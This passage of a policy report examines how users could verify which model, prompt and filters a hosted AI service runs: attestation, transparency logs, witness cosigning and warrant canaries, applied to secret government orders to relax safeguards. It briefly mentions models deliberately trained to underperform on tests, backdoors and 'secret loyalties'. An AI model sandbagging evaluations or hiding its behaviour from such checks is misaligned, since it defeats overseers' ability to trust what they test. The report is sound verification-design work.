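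Future chips might provide better evidence. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that observes the chip's work and signs statements about it. They think this could eventually let countries verify which training techniques a developer used. But they expect it to be very difficult to prove, without exposing private details, that nobody trained a model to deliberately do badly on tests.

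Scher and Thiergart also estimate that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of further work. Of the methods available sooner, they have more confidence in whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which can cover almost any aspect of how a company builds its models. However, a gag order is designed to prevent such disclosures.

Even perfect training records might not reveal the relaxed safeguard. The developer could give the chosen accounts a separately trained version and publish nothing about it, while the records for the normal version remained accurate. The records would also show nothing if the developer only switched off a filter.

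## Can attestation prove which model is answering?

A record of training can at best identify the finished weights by their hash. A user of a hosted model also needs to know that the server has loaded those weights. Attestation can provide evidence of this if the user's device checks the chip's signed statement before sending anything.

Apple and several smaller companies already run AI services this way, mainly to keep users' data private. As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer it for the main public versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If they did, a secretly substituted model would be much easier to catch. But an exception inside the developer's approved software would still pass the check.

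### How a device checks a server

A program's own report of what it ran is weak evidence for anyone on another computer. Caleta, a tool for running models locally, hashes the weights file and will not start the model if the hash is wrong. It can also keep a record of each run, but Fisa (2026) warns in *Caleta* that this record proves nothing to a third party, because the program that ran the model also wrote the record and nobody signed it.

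Attestation gets around this by having the chip sign the record with a key that the server's operator does not control:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area, which engineers call a trusted execution environment. It encrypts the memory there, so the rest of the server and the people who run it cannot read or alter the contents.
2. As the protected area starts up, the system hashes the software that loads into it. The result is the measurement.
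3. The chip signs the measurement with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that this key belongs to one of its genuine chips.
4. The user's device checks the signature and the certificate, then compares the measurement with the versions it accepts.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request so that only the protected area can read it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

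Large models run mostly on graphics chips, and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that prompts and weights pass through those chips' memory too. Protecting only the main processor is therefore not enough.

Sol PBC, which makes a journaling app, published a worked example in November 2026. The app analyses entries with a small model on the user's computer, but people with older machines can pay to run the same model in Microsoft's cloud. As jer and extro explain in *confidential processing* (2026), the app first checks three things: AMD's signature on the processor's report, a signed statement of what the cloud machine loaded at startup, and separate evidence from the NVIDIA chip. The startup statement has to be fresh, or a server could present one from before a change.

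The app also rejects processors whose built-in software is too old. The measurements it accepts are part of its open-source code, so the company cannot change them without visibly sending everyone a new release.

### What a valid signature proves

A successful check proves that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular hash. If the check covers the weights, it also proves which weights the server loaded. The check is not evidence that the model behaves well or that the developer trained it honestly.

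Phala sells access to models on attested hardware. Its catalogue, *Private Inference*, includes a version of a DeepSeek model labelled "Uncensored". Attestation could prove to a customer that the server had loaded exactly those weights, but it would work equally well whether or not the model had any safeguards.

Knowing exactly which weights are running is still valuable if someone trustworthy has tested them. Scher and Thiergart suggest running a model on attested hardware both when evaluators test it and when the public uses it. If the measurements match, the test results apply to the model the public is using. That would fill the gap Abraham and Bucknall found at all nine companies they scored. The developer would not have to publish its weights, because a hash of the weights does not reveal them.

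### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's devices run small AI models locally and send harder requests to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a system Apple introduced in 2024 that runs on servers with its own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements for PCC, all about protecting users' data. For example, only the user may read a request, and the server must keep nothing after answering.

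Apple keeps a public log of measurements of all the code that runs on Private Cloud Compute. It also publishes every production release in compiled form, but may do so up to 90 days after the log entry. An altered release could therefore serve users for weeks before outsiders could inspect it, even if they could see that it existed.

Researchers can run each release in a simulated PCC server on a Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they can modify and debug the software and send prompts to demonstration models. Apple has also released source code for some components, including the programs that produce and check attestations. These resources are more useful for studying privacy than for learning how the model that answers iPhone users behaves.

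Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that attestation does not cover. It has paid for at least one substantial flaw in the software (Amir, *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, 2026).

An Apple device will not send a request to a Private Cloud Compute server unless the server has a valid certificate and its measured software matches a release in the public log. Apple issues the certificate only after inspecting the machine. An engineer who loaded different software onto a server would therefore cut it off from users.

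Apple also tries to stop anyone from singling out a user:

- The part of the request that the routing system can read does not identify the user.
- A single-use token shows that the request is legitimate without showing whose it is.
- Another company relays the request, which hides the device's internet address.

The system that picks a server therefore does not know whose request it is handling and cannot send one person's requests to a special machine. Apple designed this to protect people's data from attackers, but it would also make it much harder to deliver a targeted change to a model. Software inside the protected area might still recognise someone from the contents of a request. The rule for doing so would have to be either in the published software or in the weights, and nobody could read it in the weights.

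In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics chips and Google's Titan security chip. For components that could leak users' data, attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent companies. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google machine in the system. Google Cloud says the underlying software that manages the protected machines is open source. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

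The main objection to PCC is that Apple controls so much of it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment of the original design, cautioned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple also writes the software and makes the phones that check it. The expansion brought in other chip makers, but Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. If a government ordered Apple to approve a changed release, every iPhone would accept it once it was in the log.

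Apple has also commissioned an independent audit of how it prepares PCC servers for use. The audit helps with the hardware but does not cover the model.

### Where other services draw the line

Tinfoil, which hosts AI models on attested hardware, checks software and weights separately. Its *attestation architecture* explains that the chip's report covers the firmware and the core of the operating system. The weights are on read-only disks, and the system checks them against hashes that Tinfoil publishes. It uses a Linux feature that verifies each block as the server reads it. This deals with a weakness that Fisa acknowledges in Caleta, where somebody could replace a file after the check but before the model loads.

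Cohere, a Canadian developer, sells businesses a service called Model Vault, which gives each customer a separate installation. Intel runs the service that checks the evidence the chips produce. Kerner reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (2026) that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model, so that auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. A matching hash is much less useful to outsiders until they can read that software. Because the installations are separate, two customers could also run different software without noticing, unless both compare their measurements with the same published value.

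Google's Private AI Compute runs its Gemini models on Google's own chips. For the first release, Google relied on an outside audit of the design and promised to later add more ways for outsiders to verify the system. The auditor, NCC Group (2025), reviewed selected components, including the source code of one server and the system's transparency log. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open design similar to Apple's, describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify.

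System prompts and filters are harder to verify than weights. A developer can build a system prompt into the measured software, but then every small edit requires a new release, so it is more convenient to load the prompt as a setting or send it with each request. A contents page from Apple's updated security guide, which ConductAtlas saved, lists "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage how a PCC server behaves after startup. If a prompt or filter setting arrived this way, the startup measurement would not cover it, and Apple would have to verify it separately.

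A filter can run inside the protected area, where switching it off could change the measurement. But developers often want to see what their filters catch to stop misuse, which conflicts with keeping requests private. OpenAI's compromise, Private Safety Processing, gives the customer the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that attestation and similar tools can improve both safety and privacy.

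### Which secret orders would pass the check?

Suppose the developer in the running example, ordered to relax a safeguard for a few accounts, had already adopted attestation, and users' devices accepted only published versions. The result would depend on how the developer carried out the order:

| Where the exception is | Would a user's check fail? |
|---|---|
| In altered weights or software on the servers that handle the chosen accounts | Yes, if the check covers the altered part |
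| In a published release, as a rule that exempts certain accounts | No, but anyone who inspects the release could find the rule |
| In an account setting that the published software reads | No, and inspectors would see only that exemptions are possible |
| In a system prompt sent with the chosen accounts' requests | No, unless the check covers the prompt |
| In a filter on a separate, unmeasured machine | No |
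| In a second approved release that serves only the chosen accounts | No, if users' devices accept both releases |

Attestation would stop the developer from secretly substituting another model, which is otherwise one of the easiest changes to make. The developer would instead have to put the exception in software it had published or in a part of the system that nobody measures.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes protection from people who run the servers, such as a cloud company's administrators. It excludes malicious software images supplied by the model's provider. A developer acting under a secret order could provide such an image. Attestation can identify the image, but somebody still has to examine it and object if it is malicious.

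A stricter service could extend the measurement to every part listed in the table and hide users' identities from the server, as Apple does. This would block most of those versions of the order. It would be awkward for a company that sells different levels of access, as Anthropic does with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the company would have to publish each version and the rule for who gets it.

The benefit also depends on who owns the accounts. If they belong to people under surveillance, their devices would run the check and might refuse to connect to the altered server. But account owners who work for the government want the relaxed safeguard and can use an app that skips the check.

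An outsider with an ordinary account would see valid evidence from an ordinary server but learn nothing about other servers. Scher and Thiergart note that international agreements face a similar difficulty, because monitoring every running copy of a model requires knowing where all the copies are.

### Whom users still have to trust

Attestation reduces the need to trust the developer, but users have to trust several others instead:

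- Chip makers such as Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and Apple certify the keys. If one of them certified a key that was not inside a genuine chip, by mistake or under orders, users' devices would accept false statements signed with it.
- Cloud operators have the machines in their buildings. Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that the operator can stop or restart the service, and that outsiders may still observe the timing and size of requests.
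- Whoever checks the evidence could approve a bad server. This may be the maker of the user's app or, at Cohere, Intel's checking service.
- Governments may have legal power over any of these companies.

The last of these matters especially when a state orders the change. Intel, AMD, NVIDIA, Apple, Google and Microsoft are all American companies. Requiring evidence from two manufacturers, as Apple does at Google's data centres, protects well against one dishonest or careless supplier, but less well against the US government, which could send orders to both. Cohere is Canadian, but its service also depends on American chips.

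Researchers with physical access to machines have also defeated protections of this kind. NVIDIA responds that physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection, and Cohere excludes attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware. Apple says it planned for attackers who can reach its servers. It takes detailed images of the components before sealing each machine, fits a tamper switch, and has an outside observer monitor the checks when machines reach the data centre. Its anonymous routing also prevents an attacker who takes over one server from choosing whose requests go there.

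These answers are reasonable against a thief or a rogue technician, but less reassuring when a government can order the building's owner to cooperate. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

Petrie and colleagues propose sealed chips to address that problem. Any attempt to open the case would erase the chip's secret keys. The design would be fully open source, and all parties could monitor the supply chain, so that rival countries could rely on the same hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but early versions may have to compromise on security.

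Ordinary carelessness can also defeat attestation. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that a server breached at Phala was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Publishing software makes inspection possible, but someone competent still has to spend time on it. According to Miller, no professionals have audited the software behind several of the smaller services, apart from one audit in 2025. Volunteers do most of the reviewing, and four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a serious flaw in one service's encryption.

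### What the leading developers offer

OpenAI has come closest to offering attestation for its strongest models. On November 25, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a test of Private Inference with a small group of business customers. The service processes encrypted prompts on attested hardware so that OpenAI cannot read them (Faisal, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, 2026). To help protect against changes compelled by a state, OpenAI would also have to let customers identify the weights and safeguards, which is not strictly necessary for privacy.

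Anthropic has studied the same approach with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. According to Irregular, their paper *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is about securing a model's weights and keeping users' data private. Meta uses protected hardware for AI features in WhatsApp, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes, and also presents its system as a way to keep messages private.

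These projects have so far changed little for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that someone who queries a model today cannot check whether the answer came from the model the developer names.

Anthropic proposes using a cryptographic proof, which would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first commits to a particular model, much like publishing a hash of it, and then supplies a proof with each response that this model produced it. But in February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the best such proofs at thousands of times slower than running the model normally. Anthropic's new system, FlashProve, makes progress on speed, and the company hopes such proofs will eventually be useful in consumer products. A proof about the model would still not cover a filter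 that runs elsewhere.

For now, attestation is most informative for models with published weights. Anyone can download such a model, test it and compute its hash, and a suitable attested server can then prove that it has loaded the same file. Phala lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest of these models, among those it offers on protected hardware. With a closed model, users could confirm only that the server's hash matched one the developer had given them. They would also need to know that everyone else had received the same hash.

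## Can a public log expose a change made for only a few users?

Testers miss a targeted change because they get the normal version. Someone who receives an altered file can hash it, but the hash is useful only if they can compare it with everyone else's.

With a transparency log, the developer puts a hash of every version it releases on one public list, and users' devices refuse any version that is not on the list. To send even one user an altered version, the developer has to add an entry that anyone can see.

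A signature alone does not expose such a change. The Hacker News (2026) describes malicious installers for DAEMON Tools, a Windows program, that came from the program's real website and carried its developers' valid signatures. Google calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent". A developer obeying a secret order does intend to release the altered version, so the log helps against that threat only because its entries are public.

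### Hash trees

The list has to be hard to alter, even for the company that runs it. Transparency logs therefore arrange their entries in a hash tree, or Merkle tree. For a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, it works like this:

1. The operator hashes each entry.
2. It joins the hashes of A and B and hashes the result, which gives a new hash, AB. It does the same with C and D to get CD.
3. It joins AB and CD and hashes them to get a single hash, the root.

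Changing any entry in the list changes the root, so this single line of text identifies the list's exact contents. The operator signs and publishes the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log without making anyone download the rest. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the hash AB. The user's device hashes C, combines it with the hash of D to get CD, combines AB with CD, and checks that the result equals the root. In practice, nobody can construct a false entry that produces the same root.

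The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A log with 1,048,576 entries (2^20) has 20 levels, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes in total.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the operator adds entries E and F to the log above. The new root is the hash of the old root joined with EF, so someone who saved the old root needs only EF to calculate the new one. If the operator had also altered B, the result would not match the published root. Proofs for some other log sizes need a few more hashes.

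This works only if people keep old roots. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide for people who build such logs, warns that otherwise an operator could recalculate the whole tree with an altered record and nobody could tell.

### Split views and witnesses

An operator can also cheat by keeping two trees, which is called a split view. The public sees a tree that lists only the normal versions, while the target sees one with an extra entry for the altered version. Each tree is valid on its own, so the target's device would accept the proofs. Someone can detect the split only by comparing the target's root with another person's.

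Users could compare roots with each other afterwards, but Syta and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the target's internet connection can block the comparison, perhaps permanently. The altered software may also disable the check before it runs.

In the design that Syta and colleagues presented in 2016, the operator sends each new root to a group of witnesses before any device will accept it. Each witness checks that the new log extends the one it last signed, and countersigns the root only if it does. The device then checks the countersignatures, which it can do without contacting anybody.

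The number of signatures the device should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are 3f + 1 witnesses, of whom at most f are dishonest, and the device requires 2f + 1 signatures. Two conflicting roots would need 4f + 2 signatures in total, which is f + 1 more than there are witnesses, so at least f + 1 witnesses would have to sign both roots. At least one of those would be honest, and an honest witness never signs two conflicting roots, so the split view is impossible. With ten witnesses, the device would require seven signatures and the scheme would tolerate up to three dishonest witnesses.

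Syta and colleagues wanted thousands of witnesses, so that an attacker would be unlikely to hack, bribe or coerce enough of them. Collecting signatures one at a time became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses, so they arranged the witnesses in a tree, where each one combines the signatures from those below it. The final signature is usually less than 100 bytes. In a test with 8,192 simulated witnesses and a delay of 200 milliseconds between any two, a round of signing took slightly over two seconds. Adding the scheme to existing log software took 315 lines of code and would take one person less than a week.

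The group of witnesses cannot be open to everyone, because an attacker could then join thousands of times under false names. Witnessing also works better for a product that changes in batches than for one that needs a new signature every fraction of a second.

Bryan Ford, one of the scheme's designers, hoped that Apple would adopt it and thought it could be ready in less than six months, according to *Decentralized cosigning*, a 2016 mailing-list post. Boing Boing's *Using distributed code-signatures to make it much harder to order secret backdoors* (2016) reports that he also said the scheme could not catch a deliberate bug planted by an undercover NSA employee at Apple, or stop a government from making Apple weaken every device.

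### What Certificate Transparency has caught

Logs of web certificates have by far the longest track record. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a website, and a browser uses it to check that it has reached the real site. Any of hundreds of companies, called certificate authorities, can issue a certificate for any site.

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued false certificates for google.com and other sites. Somebody used the google.com certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. This was a targeted attack, since people elsewhere still received Google's real certificate.

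Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. Chrome has required new certificates to be logged since 2018, so an attacker has to publish a false certificate for it to work there. The owner of a website can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Google did this in 2015 and found that a Symantec company had issued one for google.com without permission.

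The logs are less useful when the owner of an address is not checking them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used internet directory service, without permission from Cloudflare, which runs the service. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders, according to its report *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Zhang (2025) described them publicly in *Incident Report* on September 3, about a year and a half after the first was issued, when three were still valid. Cloudflare has no evidence that anybody misused them.

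A case from 2023 is closer to state coercion. Somebody intercepted encrypted connections to jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service on rented servers in Germany. The attacker used certificates from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that logs every certificate it issues. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP* (ValdikSS, 2023) reports that the interception was discovered only because the attacker let one of the certificates expire. It had lasted up to six months by then, although The Record notes that the researchers could confirm only 90 days.

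The researchers believe that a government made the hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode, set up the interception. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* also says the German state was probably responsible, but adds that the companies might have cooperated voluntarily. The false certificates were in public logs the whole time, so an automatic alert for new certificates in jabber.ru's name could have warned its operator months earlier.

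Certificate Transparency also has a technical weakness against a state. To avoid delays, browsers usually accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate without requesting an inclusion proof. Syta and colleagues calculated that an attacker could defeat the system by coercing one certificate authority and two logs, because the logs could sign the promise and never publish the entry.

Asking the log for a proof also reveals which site the user is visiting. In 2018, Chrome relied on Google's servers to check the logs for users (agwa.name, 2018), so users had to trust Google to do it honestly. It is better for the website to send the proof with its certificate. An AI service could likewise send the proof with its reply, and the log's operator would not learn who was asking.

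### Logs for apps, code and AI models

Software companies have begun applying the same idea to their own products. Google already had a log for the operating system on its Pixel phones, and in May 2026 it added one for its Android apps. For each new version, Google publishes the hash, the hash type, the app's name and the version number. In *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, Google promises that any attempt to deploy a "one-off" version will be detectable, which is very close to what is needed to defend against targeted changes.

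But detection depends on someone using the tools Google has published for it. Google also runs the log and has only announced a plan to connect it to a public network of witnesses. Until it does, outsiders have to compare roots with one another to rule out a split view.

Go programmers get a more automatic check. By default, Go's download tool compares each public package's hash with the one in a public log and rejects the package if they differ. Sigstore, the project behind the model-signing tool, also runs Rekor, a log for software in general. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a programmer signs with a short-lived key tied to an online identity, and Rekor records the signature.

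Public logging is only partly in place for AI models that people can download. Signing a model through Sigstore leaves a public log entry, but the same tool also lets publishers sign with their own keys, which need not leave any public trace. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, finds that checking model signatures when a server downloads a model is still a manual job, and has proposed an automatic check for KServe, a popular system for running models. Hashing a model while it downloads added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, so speed is not a good reason to omit the check.

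Many people also run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on an ordinary computer, volunteers compress it by storing each weight less precisely, which changes the hash. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to recreate them under the study's rules. The problem looks fixable, though. In a trial on four collections, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the publishers had left out and recreated seven of eight files exactly.

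### What an AI developer would have to log

Users of hosted models usually have no log to consult. Cesarano and Monperrus mention a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, with no public record of what had changed. They conclude that companies selling access to their own models can replace what they serve whenever they like.

A log of the weights alone would leave most of the system uncovered. The developer would also have to log the other parts that shape an answer:

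| Part | How often it is likely to change | What publishing a hash might give away |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | With each new or retrained model | That a new version exists, and since when |
| **System prompt** | A few times in a model's life | The wording, if somebody can guess it |
| **Filters** | Whenever the developer finds a new weakness | When to start probing for mistakes in the new filter |
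| **Routing rules** | Possibly many times a day | How many versions and experiments are running |

The figure for prompts comes from the prompts Anthropic publishes. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted between one and four updates for each model on Anthropic's list. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers published no prompts for their leading models. Anthropic's list does not cover the service businesses use to build on Claude or include descriptions of the tools the model can use.

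A public log could handle the number of changes. A developer that logged 100 changes a day would take almost 29 years to fill the million-entry log described earlier, and witnesses could sign a whole batch at once. Routing would be manageable if the developer logged the routing rules rather than each routing decision.

Publishing hashes would harm a developer less than publishing the files, since a hash does not reveal the weights. A short prompt or rule is easier to expose, because an outsider can guess the text, hash the guess and see whether it matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, and revealing the number only to people who are entitled to check. Competitors would still learn when the developer released new versions, and the developer could no longer fix an embarrassing mistake without leaving a record.

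Developers often test a new version on a small share of users, which is a harder problem because a log would contain many legitimate entries that apply to only a few people. Some customers also have special versions by agreement, as the partners with access to Mythos 5 do. An altered version made for a government could go unnoticed among these. If each entry had to state the version's purpose and roughly how many accounts it reached, a version for twelve people with no end date would stand out, but a developer under orders could lie about the purpose and the number of accounts.

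The user of a hosted model has no file to look up in the log, so the server also needs attestation, as in Apple's Private Cloud Compute. The user's device can then require an inclusion proof and enough witness signatures for each attested component.

With these checks in place, the developer in the running example could not secretly give a few people under surveillance a version with a relaxed safeguard. Their devices would reject an unlogged version, and the witnesses would refuse to sign a split view. The developer would have to log the altered version or put the exception somewhere the log did not cover.

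### Who would inspect the entries?

If the developer logs the altered version, outsiders would see only a new hash. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that a model's identity does not establish that the model is trustworthy.

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes between checking that a log is working correctly and checking that its entries are safe. Standard software can do the first, and the guide warns that people then often forget the second. With web certificates, the second check has an obvious candidate, because the owner of a site knows which certificates it asked for. For an AI model, the only party that knows which versions are legitimate is the developer, which in this case is under a gag order.

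Someone else therefore needs access to the versions that the hashes identify. The developer could agree in advance to let independent auditors test every logged version, including those that reach only a few accounts. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses could give two signatures, one confirming that they have seen an entry and another that they have checked it. For an AI model, the first would take seconds and the second might take weeks, so devices would probably have to accept new versions on the first signature and rely on a warning if later tests found a problem.

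A developer unwilling to show its models to auditors could promise to release the logged files after some years, once they had lost their commercial value. That would not help the people affected at the time. But officials ordering a change would know that the altered version would have a permanent, dated entry in the log, and that anyone who later obtained the file could prove the developer had served it.

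## What if the state can also compel the people who verify?

Logs and attestation work only if somebody outside the developer is free to object. Witnesses, auditors, log operators and chip makers are all subject to some government's laws, and a government that can order a developer to relax a safeguard may be able to give them orders too. It could tell an auditor to report nothing unusual, or tell a log's operator to show one customer a different list from the one everyone else sees. It could also order the change publicly.

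### Spreading signatures across countries

The usual defence is to involve people in several countries. Suppose users' devices accept a new version of a model only if at least five of seven named signers have approved it. Three signers are in the United States, the other four are abroad, and the US government can compel only the three.

Suppose an update needs signatures from five of seven people, three of whom are under one government's jurisdiction. If that government orders the developer to relax a safeguard and the three to approve the result, the altered version is two signatures short. Officials would have to persuade two foreign signers, who could refuse and tell the public. But the government can also order its three signers to withhold their signatures. The remaining four are too few to approve any update, including one that fixes a flaw the government would like to keep.

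Changing the number of signatures required reduces one risk and increases the other:

| Signatures required, out of seven | Foreign signers the government must win over to approve a version | Can it block every update? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | No |
| 4 | One | No |
| 5 | Two | Yes |
| 6 | Three | Yes |
| 7 | All four | Yes |

If a state can compel c of n signers and a version needs t signatures, the state cannot approve a version alone when c < t, and cannot block one when n − c ≥ t. Both conditions can hold only if the state can compel fewer than half the signers.

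Requiring four signatures would meet both conditions here, but the government would then need only one bribed or frightened foreign signer to approve an altered version. Adding three signers in other countries and requiring six signatures out of ten would be safer. The government would then need three foreign signatures to approve a version and could not block one. Governments can also cooperate. If two of the four foreign signers in the original group were in Britain, the American and British governments could together compel five signatures.

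This arithmetic assumes that signers examine what they approve. Witnesses who only countersign a log are easier to get around. The log's operator could show the normal list to two of the free witnesses and the altered list to the other two. If the three compelled witnesses signed both, each list would have five signatures.

The signers can use separate keys or share one through threshold signing. The shared key can be a number that defines part of a degree-four curve, with each signer holding one point on the curve. Five points determine such a curve, just as two points determine a straight line, so any five signers can produce a signature together, and they never have to assemble the key. Four points leave every possible key equally likely. But a joint signature usually doesn't show who took part, while separate signatures let users see whether all five signers were in allied countries.

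SpiderOak, an American backup company, used to put three signatures on its regular statement that it had received no secret orders. One employee signed the text and sent it to two colleagues in other parts of the world to sign, according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site. The process was slow because staff kept their keys on offline machines, and the company dropped it in 2018. All three signers worked for SpiderOak, so a government could still have pressured them through their employer.

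Foreign signers who examine a model also need access to it, which a government can take away. The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to a company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. An auditor in Switzerland who was testing either model would have had to stop, although a witness who signed only hashes could have continued.

### When the order is public

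People could notice that directive without a log. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. Willison wrote a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The 37th attempt failed at 9:59 p.m., with a message recommending Opus 4.8 instead.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) called the order the most significant incursion by officials into an AI company's operations so far. An executive order earlier that month had set up a pre-release review of powerful models and declared that the government would not force companies to comply. HSF Kramer (2026) describes the review as "not-so 'voluntary'" because it is backed by the threat of export controls.

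The public knew about the June order but could not judge the reasons for it. Even Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. In later tests, the company found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws that had worried the government.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a "fragile truce". Anthropic has since promised to give government partners early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. Early testing is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it also lets officials ask for changes before the public has seen any version of the model. A log of released versions would contain no earlier version to compare with, so outsiders could compare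 the model only with the published specification.

### Warrant canaries and transparency reports

Verifiers and developers under a gag order might still be able to warn people with a warrant canary. For example, an AI developer could state every month that no government had secretly ordered it to change a model, and stop making the statement if it became false.

Apple published an early canary in November 2013, saying it had never received an order for user data under the Patriot Act, an American counter-terrorism law. The statement disappeared about a year later, according to Technically Private's *Warrant canaries, security theater, and you*. Pinterest reported zero national security requests every quarter until 2015, when it switched to reporting "0-249" every six months. EFF, an American digital rights group, saw this as a strong hint that a request had arrived, since Pinterest could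 otherwise have kept reporting zero.

EFF and its partners tracked warrant canaries for a year, then closed the project. Their list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 in that time, but most of the changes they saw were hard to interpret. Companies updated their canaries late, moved them to new web addresses, or let them disappear and then restored them unchanged, which caused many false alarms.

When SpiderOak replaced its warrant canary with a transparency report every six months, it insisted the canary had only changed. Schneier (2018), in *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, thought the company had either received an order and had to pretend otherwise, or had misunderstood how canaries work, but nobody outside the company could tell which.

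The law on canaries is also uncertain. In the United States, the defence of canaries rests on the First Amendment's limits on compelled speech. According to an EFF text that beSpacific reposted, there was no known case in which a court had upheld an order to make a false statement, but no court had yet ruled on canaries. Schneier (2015), in *Australia Outlaws Warrant Canaries*, doubted that judges would tolerate the trick and could imagine a secret warrant that forbade a company to let its canary lapse.

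Australia had just made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to reveal "the existence or non-existence" of a journalist information warrant. Authorities need such a warrant to search journalists' communications records for their sources. The offence is narrower than Schneier's title suggests and would not cover an order to change an AI model, but a legislature could easily reuse the wording. Governments may not need a new law. A reader commenting on Schneier's post noted that officials could send every company one trivial order, after which none could honestly say it had never received any.

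Transparency reports, which give totals instead of a yes or no, are legally safer but less informative. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish counts of government requests for user data. Where the law allows, they could also report demands to change a model and the number of accounts affected. This would be most useful before any order arrives, while a developer can still report exactly zero.

### Whistleblowers

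A canary works only if the company decides to let it lapse, whereas a whistleblower can act against the company's wishes. Scher and Thiergart trust whistleblower programmes partly because such programmes have strong precedents. Precedents involving secret state pressure include Edward Snowden and the sources for the Yahoo story.

Snowden's case also shows the personal risk of disclosure. The US government charged him under the Espionage Act in 2013, and he has lived in Russia ever since. An engineer who revealed a secret order to relax a safeguard would face a similar choice between prosecution and exile if the order was classified.

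Whistleblower laws often don't protect a verifier who reveals a secret order, because they mainly cover reports of illegal acts and the order may be lawful. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a 2024 open letter that this focus on illegal acts left out many AI risks that were not yet regulated. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive also leaves national rules on classified information in place.

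American law lets staff and contractors of intelligence agencies take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress. Someone at an AI company with classified contracts might be able to use this route, but it is doubtful whether an engineer could if their employer had only received an order. A law written for AI staff could let them report any secret change to someone outside the executive branch, such as a judge or a legislative committee, without breaking a gag order. The public would still not know about the change.

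The developer can also make a leak more likely by requiring several people to sign off on each change. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* recommends this to guard against rogue employees, but under a secret order, more people would also have to keep the secret.

### Making quiet compliance impossible

A company could instead design its product so that the company cannot secretly obey an order. It would have to hide users' identities, log every version, and leave out any way to make exceptions for particular accounts. The company could then carry out an order only by publishing a changed release.

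The company has to do this before an order arrives, and some governments can stop it from doing so. In Britain, a notification notice could require the company to tell ministers about the new design, and they could then use a technical capability notice to make the company keep the ability it was about to remove.

Such a design also slows the developer down. Anthropic says it will begin deploying protections against the most severe attacks on its safeguards as soon as it has confirmed how serious they are, but waiting for five signatures from several countries could take hours or days. The developer might want a faster route for changes that only tighten a safeguard, but people would have to test each change first, because checking signatures doesn't show whether a new filter is stricter or looser.

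### When a company withdraws its product

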